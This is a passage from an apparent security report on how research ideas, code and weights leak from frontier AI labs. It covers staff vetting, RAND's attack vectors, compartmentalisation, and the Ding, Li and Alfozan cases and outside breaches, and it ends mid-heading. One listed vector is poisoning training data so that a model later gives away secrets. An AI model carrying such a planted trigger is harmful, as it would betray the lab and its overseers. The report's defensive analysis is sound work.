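Besides restricting access in case some employees are dishonest, labs can vet staff to try to keep such people out of sensitive jobs. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Gekker and colleagues propose going further by adapting the methods that governments use to vet defence and intelligence staff.

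Most technology companies check only criminal records and previous employment. A government security clearance also covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. It may involve a polygraph test, and lying to the investigators can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues propose that the government extend formal clearances to AI lab researchers in sensitive roles, or that investigators use selected parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Either way, companies would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly. Even cleared staff would see only what their work required.

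Companies would need government help with much of this because they lack the legal authority for some of the inquiries. Gekker and colleagues call for clear rules on which firms must comply and how the government would protect the information it receives. They also warn that overly restrictive vetting can slow research, deter talented applicants and make a lab depend on a few cleared people. The experts who ranked the paper's priorities placed enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important.

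Vetting may uncover a false identity or debts that make a person open to bribery. It is less likely to detect a political belief that someone keeps private, and it cannot detect a grievance that has not yet developed. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, says in the Journal's article that companies that verify a person's identity and then trust them can miss a threat that grows over time. He has a commercial interest in continuous monitoring, but RAND's examples of spies support his point. Ana Montes worked for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen spied from within the FBI. Both had employers that vet their staff far more thoroughly than an ordinary company does.

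The most sensitive part of the debate is about employees' nationality. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. The Journal reports that several Trump administration officials consider the employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Foreign governments do recruit and place agents, and they can pressure an employee by threatening relatives who still live under their control.

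Vetting based on these concerns could easily become discrimination. Questions about foreign contacts and travel put anyone with family abroad at a disadvantage, whatever they have done, and a cautious company may stop hiring people from certain countries. Gekker and colleagues mention the danger of losing talent but do not discuss bias against foreign staff in their proposal. Nationality is also a poor guide to security risk. If one of a lab's 1,000 foreign employees were a spy, excluding them all would remove 999 innocent people and do nothing about a citizen with debts or a grudge.

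Gekker and colleagues want employees to report worrying contacts voluntarily, and suspicion of foreign staff could weaken this defence too. Foreign nationals may be among the people a foreign agency is most likely to approach or threaten, but they have a strong reason to stay silent if they expect to lose their access or their job for reporting it.

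## The view that code and research ideas are much easier to take than weights

People who think code and research ideas are easier to take than weights argue that a lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but can't confine its training methods that way because many of its staff have to learn and use them. A limit on copying may stop an employee from leaving with the weights, but it does little to stop one who remembers how the lab trained them.

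Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their July 2026 study of algorithmic insights. They think completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and may be impossible, although a lab can still reduce the risk a good deal.

Ideas are more exposed than code. Source code files are small, but a thief still has to get into a laptop, an account or a shared repository to copy them. An idea can also pass from one person to another without any file. The RAND study is mainly about ideas and treats code as one of the places where people write them down, so it supports the view more strongly for ideas than for code.

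### How RAND studied the question

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by sending in their assessments separately. Before the workshop, they rated how feasible each attack was and how well each defence worked. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later collected comments on a draft.

Most of the participants were security specialists, including three experts in human intelligence (collecting secrets through people). RAND lists only one participant under AI research. The group was therefore better qualified to judge how an idea might get out of a lab than how much an outsider could do with it.

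The study covers 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's earlier work on weights. Thirty-eight of them come from that work. The other six are new:

- former employees who take information or knowledge with them;
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a conversation that seems innocent;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- watching or listening from inside it, for example with a hidden device;
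- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives away secrets.

The first five exploit what people say, show or remember. They hardly matter for a file that nobody can read aloud.

RAND's 2024 study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, printed a feasibility score for every vector and class of attacker. The 2026 study refers readers to an appendix for its full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject, and the published report gives no score for any individual vector. Its experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought an attack feasible, even if none thought it would probably succeed. Readers can't use these results to estimate a lone attacker's chances, even as roughly as the 2024 scores allow.

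### Mistakes that help the weakest attacker

The experts rated several routes as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These include exposed login details, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these routes require little technical skill and work mainly because the defender's staff or procedures fail.

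Such mistakes are common. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, about 5.5 of every 1,000 saved changes contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret. A frontier lab probably does better than the average GitHub user, but it also has many people writing code quickly and trying new tools.

A single mistake can expose a lab's research ideas more easily than its model weights. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, a researcher's laptop contains no weights, so an intruder who gets into it still has to do most of the work of reaching them. But the laptop may contain experiment notes, draft papers, chat logs and code from abandoned projects, and if the idea the intruder wants is in those files, there is little left to do.

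A lab's own AI tools can also expose restricted code. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee code from files they aren't allowed to open. The employee may not notice, but an intruder who has taken over the employee's account could ask for such code deliberately.

### Conversations, screens and hidden recorders

The experts were most concerned about human intelligence gathering, although a lone professional received the lowest mark for every form of it in the 2024 scores. The new vectors explain much of this apparent conflict. Bribery takes money and placing an agent in a company takes long preparation, but talking to a researcher at a conference may cost no more than a ticket. The experts also worried about employees accidentally giving secrets away in casual conversation or during a presentation.

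Elicitation works well on researchers because openness is part of their profession. They discuss technical problems with strangers at poster sessions and dinners, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The person asking must know enough to keep the conversation going and recognise a valuable answer, so elicitation suits another AI researcher better than a professional hacker. RAND's scale defines lone outsiders by their skill in information security, so it is of little use for judging who would be good at elicitation.

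Eavesdropping means secretly picking up speech or images. The eavesdropper may sit at the next table, look through a window, leave a recorder in a meeting room or take control of a microphone already there. The device that OpenAI says it traced to one of its employees, who has not been convicted, would be such a recorder.

Eavesdropping is much more useful for stealing ideas than weights because ideas take far less information to convey. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 27 kilobytes of text in half an hour, enough to explain many training techniques. Reading out one terabyte of weights at the same speed would take about 2,100 years. Eavesdropping can help a weight thief only with an earlier step, for example if someone mentions a password or says where a copy is stored.

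Screens are just as exposed. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. But the experiment counted any sensitive information, and a customer list is easier to recognise at a glance than an important line of training code.

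An eavesdropper also can't choose the topic. Listening for long enough may turn up some secret, but an attacker who wants a particular method may wait months without hearing it. Even fragments can be useful, though. One theme of RAND's workshop was the value of knowing what doesn't work, since a rival who hears that an expensive experiment failed can avoid repeating it.

The experts disagreed about how much protection against surveillance is needed. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth the money, but most from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. At level 3, RAND adds measures to stop people looking in through windows, and at level 4 it adds soundproof rooms. Its additions at level 2, which is meant to defend against a lone professional, include training in how to avoid giving secrets away but neither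 of these physical measures.

### Suppliers and contractors

Other companies also hold much of what a lab knows. They include cloud providers, the makers of chat and document tools, security firms whose products can read the codebase, and consultants who work on the lab's systems. Each protects the information with its own staff and controls, which the lab can only partly inspect. A chat service has no reason to store the weights, but it may store years of discussion about how to train them.

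The risk grows with the number of suppliers. If 20 suppliers each hold sensitive material, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 33%. These figures are illustrative, and many breaches would expose nothing important. An attacker might also break into a supplier for another reason and never realise that the files included a lab's research.

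Suppliers also provide software that runs inside the lab, including many free packages that AI developers rely on. Someone who gets malicious code into a popular package may reach every company that installs it, as happened with a component of the AI toolkit PyTorch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report high scores for attacks through software at every level of capability. Tampering with hardware is much harder for one person because it requires physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-term presence. At level 3, a lab reviews each outside component and locks the version it uses, so that a malicious update cannot be installed unnoticed.

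An attacker can also pose as a supplier or research partner. RAND associates elaborate front companies mainly with states, but it also gives the example of sending a conference invitation to gather information, which one person could do. A contractor who already works for the lab doesn't need to pose as anyone else.

### How much a stolen idea is worth

The main objection to this view is that code and research ideas may be easy to steal but of little use to the thief, since a training recipe can't produce a model without data, engineers and computing power.

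The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good ideas can make AI models much cheaper to develop, though still expensive. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public documents suggest that DeepSeek matched leading US models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing and budget, partly through better algorithms. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run, not counting earlier research and experiments. That is 560 times the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional. Analysts estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on hardware was well over $500 million.

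A lone thief would also find it hard to tell whether a stolen recipe works. Running a stolen model for a few minutes shows whether it is genuine, but testing a method for training large models may require training one. RAND recommends exploiting this at level 4 by planting slightly altered recipes, each traceable to the person who received it. Buyers would have similar doubts, so an unknown seller would find it harder to sell an idea.

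Rivals can also learn ideas by hiring people who know them. An engineer who changes jobs can usually use their general skill and experience lawfully, though not their former employer's trade secrets. RAND warns that former employees may not recognise that something they know is proprietary. A company that can hire the right person may have little reason to buy stolen documents. This suggests that ideas are hard to keep in, but it is also a reason to doubt that stealing them does much extra harm.

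Rivals may also work out the idea for themselves. Some ideas are visible in the finished product. RAND gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Other developers could notice and imitate this once the models were public. Other ideas leave no trace that an outsider could detect. RAND gives no figures on how often rivals find an idea independently.

The value of a theft depends on how much time it saves. At the pace of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, a developer who obtained all of the field's new methods one month early would need about 8% less computing power, and getting them three months early would save 23%. A single idea would normally bring only part of that saving, so the thief's gain from most ideas is modest and temporary. But a method that nobody else finds for years could be worth more than any single model.

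These objections apply least to techniques that improve a finished model with little computing. They also matter less if the thief wants to embarrass or harm the lab, because publishing an idea takes no computing.

### Compartmentalisation

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. This limits how much a thief can get from one account, laptop or employee. For example, a lab might separate its training methods from its work on data, or its current systems from its plans.

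Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher on its data team needs to know how well the new method works with different kinds of data. The table shows how she would find this out at each security level, and what an attacker would get by taking over her account.

| Security level | How the researcher gets her answer | What an attacker gets from her account |
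|---|---|---|
| Below level 1 | A colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| Level 1 | She reads the recipe in a repository open to all staff | The whole recipe and other teams' insights |
| Level 2 | Her manager asks the training team, which sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| Level 3 | An authorised colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer | Her own team's material and the summary, with alerts if the attacker requests much more |
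| Level 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark | Still only the summary from the training team, whose files have separate encryption keys |
| Level 5 | Staff carry the summary between isolated buildings on a storage device | No network path to the training team's systems |

For a lone outsider, the biggest change comes at level 2, where one employee's login no longer gives access to every team's research. This level requires hardly any new technology, but it depends on managers being willing to refuse requests. The protection is lost if a busy training team sends the whole document instead of writing a summary.

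Compartments do less against insiders. They stop an employee from collecting secrets across the company, and at level 3 they leave a record of anyone who tries, but they can't take away what a member of the training team already knows. Some people, such as executives and the engineers who run shared systems, also need to know about several projects. RAND bars staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments only at level 5. When an employee leaves, the lab can close their accounts, collect their devices and remind them of their confidentiality agreement, but it has to rely on them to honour it.

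### The price of secrecy

Secrecy slows research because progress often comes from combining the work of different teams. A researcher who gets a summary may not know what to ask next, and the colleague who wrote it may not realise which detail matters to her. Two teams can also repeat the same failed experiment if neither is allowed to see the other's results.

OpenAI seems to have faced this problem while developing o1, its first reasoning model. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office areas. The rule makes secrets harder to overhear, but some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work under.

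The burden on staff rises steeply with the level. RAND considers it minimal at levels 1 and 2 and expects staff to start noticing the restrictions at level 3. At level 4, they can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and need approval for international travel. They also can't use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside company. At level 5, they may have to live on or near the site. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against attacks by states, so a lab worried only about lone attackers could stop at level 3.

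The experts in RAND's study agreed that compartmentalisation is essential and largely agreed about what the first two levels should contain. They disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas are valuable enough to justify the disruption that stricter measures would cause. They seldom disagreed about the facts, and both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive.

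## What employees are known or alleged to have taken

Engineers at Google, xAI and OpenAI have each been prosecuted or sued over confidential material from their own employer. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google. xAI has sued Xuechen Li over its source code, and Abdulrahman Alfozan is awaiting trial over secret recordings at OpenAI. The claims against Li and Alfozan are still allegations, and none of the three cases has proven that an employee stole model weights.

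### Linwei Ding and Google's AI data centres

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in the company's supercomputing data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors said he uploaded this information to his personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. They first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a 2025 indictment. Their evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages.

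Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that the files included detailed designs for Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and for systems built on graphics processors. Others covered a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. These secrets concern the machines Google trains its models on, not the models themselves.

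A thousand files over that period is about three a day, which could easily pass for ordinary work. The total was also small. Two thousand pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, come to six megabytes. Even if drawings brought that to a gigabyte, Ding could have sent it all out in 104 days under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, less than a third of the time he took. The limit would have made almost no difference to him, although sending out a weights file under it would take centuries.

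Around June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, Ding was reportedly in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names it as Rongshu and reports that in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. In a document he circulated that November, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said it needed only to copy, upgrade and adapt it for China. Prosecutors said that Ding told Google about neither company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make him seem to be at the office.

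In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. More than 18 months had passed since the first upload, and Google had apparently not found the uploads.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria ruled that the evidence was too weak to show that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that China's government would benefit.

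On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. The legal maximum was ten years for each trade secret count.

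Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to him.

The August ruling makes Ding's case more relevant to the threat from lone attackers. If the espionage counts had stood, he would have looked more like part of a state's effort. His remaining convictions are for copying files for his own commercial purposes, which makes him the clearest confirmed example of a lone insider at a frontier lab.

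### Xuechen Li and xAI's source code

Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, which makes the Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) says he helped develop and train Grok and had access to components across the company's entire range of technology. It alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

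Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of xAI's "entire code base". *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, summarises the claim as an upload of all xAI's source code to a personal cloud account. The firm says the code behind a frontier model runs to millions of lines, far more than the training pipeline in RAND's example. Five million lines of forty characters each would still take up only 200 megabytes, which fits easily on a laptop.

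xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from security software. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and ten days after Li's last day at work. The software was supposed to prevent such transfers as well as detect them. On xAI's own account, it recorded this one without stopping it, and nobody acted on the record until Li had gone. On his last day he had signed a statement that he had returned all company material, and xAI says it relied on that.

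According to xAI, Li met its representatives on 14 and 15 August with his lawyer present and admitted, in person and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken files and tried to hide it. A written admission would be strong evidence, but the description of it comes from the company suing him.

When xAI sued on 28 August, 17 days after the discovery, it still could not see what Li's most important account contained. xAI says that he changed the account's password on the day it first wrote to him, and that he later claimed not to remember the new one. It also says it found accounts he had not disclosed.

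On 2 September Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts temporarily for examination. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) also barred him from work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its material was gone. Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order, but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The judge found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a finding that Li stole anything. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

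xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that Lin dismissed that case on 15 June 2026 and barred xAI from bringing it again. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li copied the files.

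The presentation shows how hard it is to separate a candidate's experience from a former employer's secrets. xAI argued that Li had discussed information related to Grok 4's release. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's trade secrets.

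xAI accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and internal material to a personal device before he joined OpenAI. Courthouse News reports that one of two engineers in the case allegedly copied files that included a recording of a meeting in which Elon Musk, xAI's founder, spoke. Lin found that xAI had alleged no facts to show that its former employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

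Such use would be hard to prove even if it had happened. Beck Reed Riden points out that the developers of large models can't fully explain how those models work, so an outsider can hardly trace one ability to one stolen file. Courts have sometimes inferred use from a rival's speed. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused former senior staff of copying its code and founding a competitor. Ten weeks after one of them left, the competitor publicly showed driving abilities that an expert told the court it could not have developed in that time. But AI labs release new abilities so often that a sudden improvement at one of them would hardly stand out.

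### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recordings at OpenAI

Ding and Li had access to their employers' files through their jobs, but Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI from July 2025, allegedly tried to record meetings he had no permission to attend. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. People often used the room, which Alfozan had no permission to use, to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

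*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in an FBI agent's sworn statement. About six weeks before staff found the recorder, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's AI assistant for staff where important meetings took place and where the company met outside partners. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed him near the room on ten days in September, but the room itself had no camera until after staff found the recorder. On 5 October the new camera filmed him looking behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in his bag the same day. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

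Having a reason to be in the building mattered more here than having an employee's login. RAND's experts had worried about this kind of eavesdropping, and the case suggests that an engineer who isn't included in senior meetings can still try to learn what executives discuss. The lab's own AI assistant also allegedly helped find a target, though its answers concerned meeting rooms, not restricted files.

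After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). OpenAI did not mention research ideas or business plans, the main subjects of meetings in that room. It also made the statement before investigators reported what was on Alfozan's computer.

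OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any file on it, so it was unclear at first whether he had recorded anything. In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many involved what might be trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. Prosecutors said he had used AI to transcribe recordings, sorted them by date and subject, and uploaded some to Dropbox, an online storage service. On his phone they found pictures of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership". Prosecutors have not made public what people said in the recordings.

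At a hearing on 19 October, Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan before trial. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that prosecutors said he was "mere days" from leaving for Saudi Arabia, his home country, when the FBI arrested him. They also said that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to fly out the next day. His lawyer, William Pernik, said that Alfozan had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, so that they could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. Pernik also said that Alfozan had strong ties to the United States and was weeks away from citizenship.

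The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting conversations. Prosecutors later said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making the recordings. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to its government.

Prosecutors then became more cautious. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in mid-November they said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade secret material on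 Alfozan's computer. Having this material does not prove that he stole it, and he is not charged with theft. Another of his lawyers, David Rizk, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his connections to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

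If the allegations are true, Alfozan was an insider with a cheap device, but it is still unclear whether he was acting for himself. If he was working for Saudi officials, the case counts as a state operation rather than a lone attack. A court may never have to settle this, because the charge of interception does not depend on whom the recordings were for.

### How long discovery took

The table compares the time between the first known or alleged copying and its discovery.

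| Employee and company | Material | Type of asset | Time to discovery | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Technical documents | Apparently more than 18 months from the first upload | Guilty of trade secret theft; appealing |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Allegedly the entire code base | Source code | 17 days, according to xAI | Civil suit; temporary restraining order in September 2025 |
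| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly dozens of recorded meetings and pictures of a confidential document | Conversations and business plans | Two days for the recorder; up to four weeks for the earliest recordings | Criminal charge of interception; pleads not guilty |

The two days in Alfozan's case apply only to the recorder that staff found. If prosecutors are right that he recorded meetings throughout September, he had been doing so for up to four weeks when they found it. OpenAI might not have known about the earlier recordings until investigators searched his computer.

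Li allegedly copied material three days before he resigned, whereas Ding started about a year and a half before he left. A lab that checks only a departing employee's last few weeks of activity might catch someone like Li, but would have missed every upload Ding made in 2022.

All of these discoveries would have come too late to protect model weights on an unrestricted network, where a thief could send out a file the size of Kimi K3 within hours. With a cap of one megabit a second, a delay like xAI's 17 days would let a thief take 184 gigabytes, or 12% of the file. That is slightly more than the tenth that RAND advises treating as the part worth stealing. Under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the thief would get only about a ten-thousandth of the file in the same time.

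This comparison may be too pessimistic, because a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes is easier to notice than a few documents, and a lab may watch its weight servers more closely than its laptops. But the table can include only discovered cases, and undiscovered thefts could have lasted much longer.

### Why the cases involve documents and code

Ding's conviction shows that one employee can take a large collection of technical documents from a frontier lab over many months. If xAI's account is correct, one engineer can also take a whole code base. Both cases fit the view that documents and code are much easier to take than weights, but three cases are too few to show how much easier.

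The absence of weights from these cases may mean that the labs protect them better. It may also reflect what the employees wanted. An engineer moving to a rival lab, as Li was, has little use for a finished copy of his old employer's model. The rival has its own models and could hardly offer a stolen one to customers without someone recognising it. Code and methods can help with the next project and are much harder to identify afterwards. Ding wanted to build a computing platform, so the designs of Google's machines were more useful to him than any single model.

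These cases don't show what would happen if an employee tried to steal a model for a different reason, such as to publish it or use it without restrictions. Li reportedly had access to every part of xAI's technology, but xAI describes his job too generally to establish whether he could have copied Grok's weights.

At least two of the three do not seem to have needed money urgently. xAI says Li had just received about $7 million from selling his shares, with the last payment arriving on the day of the alleged copying. Alfozan's lawyer said his client had about $1 million in an investment account. A check for debts would probably not have raised concern about either man.

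## What outsiders are known to have reached

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that as of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, by insiders or outsiders. It adds that leading AI companies had suffered other security breaches.

In the breaches that came to light in 2026, intruders reached employees' devices, login details, source code, a supplier's files and a model that its maker had restricted, but no evidence has emerged that any of them copied a weights file. On 5 December 2026, Mehta still described weight theft as something hackers could do rather than something they had done, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

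### Two models that leaked

RAND counts one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. This doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues, because the people who leaked these weights did not have to break in and steal them.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the files. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The model's age may be why RAND wrote "arguably".

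Each leak needed only one person with a copy and an internet connection. Neither company could take its model back, because people had already saved the files. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at sixteen bits each, and the public downloaded and shared it without much trouble. A model the size of Kimi K3, which is twelve times as large, would only have taken longer to download.

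The leaks of 2023 and 2024 are a warning mainly for labs that let other organisations hold a copy of the weights, because each holder adds employees whom the lab did not hire and can't monitor. A lab that keeps every copy on its own servers avoids this risk, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well it would withstand a hacker.

### Email, product code and a staff forum

Bengio and colleagues give an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as their example of a breach. Microsoft has disclosed two such intrusions in recent years. In July 2023 it said that hackers based in China had read the email of about 25 organisations that used its service. In January 2024 it said that Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read the email of some of Microsoft's own senior leaders and security staff.

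State-backed groups carried out both operations, but the Russian group began by guessing the password of an old test account, which one person could do. Microsoft later said the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories. Microsoft did not mention model weights in its statements.

Lapsus$, a criminal group, took Microsoft source code without state support. In March 2022 it published files that it said came from Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft confirmed that the group had taken over one account with limited access. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks. The case shows that young hackers without much money could take code from a company as large as Microsoft. However, they worked as a group, and the code belonged to ordinary products from before ChatGPT's release.

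The intrusion that best fits a lone outsider happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. According to the newspaper's two sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

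If OpenAI's executives were right, one person has already taken algorithmic insights from a frontier lab. This supports the view that ideas are easier to take than weights, since staff had written the ideas down in a forum for open discussion. It is unclear how much the hacker gained, because OpenAI has not published what the hacker read, and a forum post may contain a valuable method or only a complaint about a failed experiment. The belief that the hacker was a lone individual also comes from OpenAI, which had failed to prevent the breach, and the newspaper named no suspect.

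### One infected package at two AI companies

In May 2026 a single attack reached both OpenAI and Mistral through TanStack, a free collection of tools that many programmers use to build web applications. On 11 May a group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack publishes its software and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The infected packages installed a program that searched developers' devices for passwords and other credentials.

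Two of those devices belonged to OpenAI employees. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the malware had reached a "limited subset" of the internal code repositories that the two employees could use. The malware took credentials from those repositories. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property or production systems, seen user data or altered its software. It still decided to replace the security certificates for its Mac applications and asked users to update the applications by 12 June.

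OpenAI's statement is compatible with the news that malware got into its source code. The malware was looking for logins, and a program can search a repository for passwords without sending out the rest of the code. An attacker could have used the stolen credentials for a second attack if OpenAI had not noticed in time. OpenAI published the statement two days after the infected packages appeared, so "no evidence" reflects an early stage of the investigation.

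Mistral lost more. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP offered 450 Mistral repositories for sale, totaling about five gigabytes. The group said they contained code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. It asked for $25,000 or less and threatened to publish them all if nobody bought them within a week. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software kits it gives to developers. It said the data did not come from its core repositories, and that its research and testing environments, hosted services and user data were safe.

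Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since a thief wants a good price and a company wants to reassure its customers. The accounts are also partly compatible, because a repository outside the core may still contain training code, for example from a finished experiment.

Five gigabytes is about a third of one percent of the Kimi K3 download. With outgoing data capped at one megabit a second, a thief could send out five gigabytes in 11 hours, while Kimi K3 would take months. Under RAND's much stricter example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the same five gigabytes would take 17 months, so a cap that low could protect even a large collection of code.

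TeamPCP asked for no more than $25,000 for 450 repositories, though Amodei has said that a few lines of code can hold a secret worth $100 million. The files may have contained nothing so valuable, but the low price would also make sense if unknown sellers have trouble selling research secrets.

In September someone again offered Mistral code for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the code closely resembled the files from May and that Mistral denied being hacked a second time. The offer is therefore weak evidence of a new intrusion.

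### How large a group TeamPCP was

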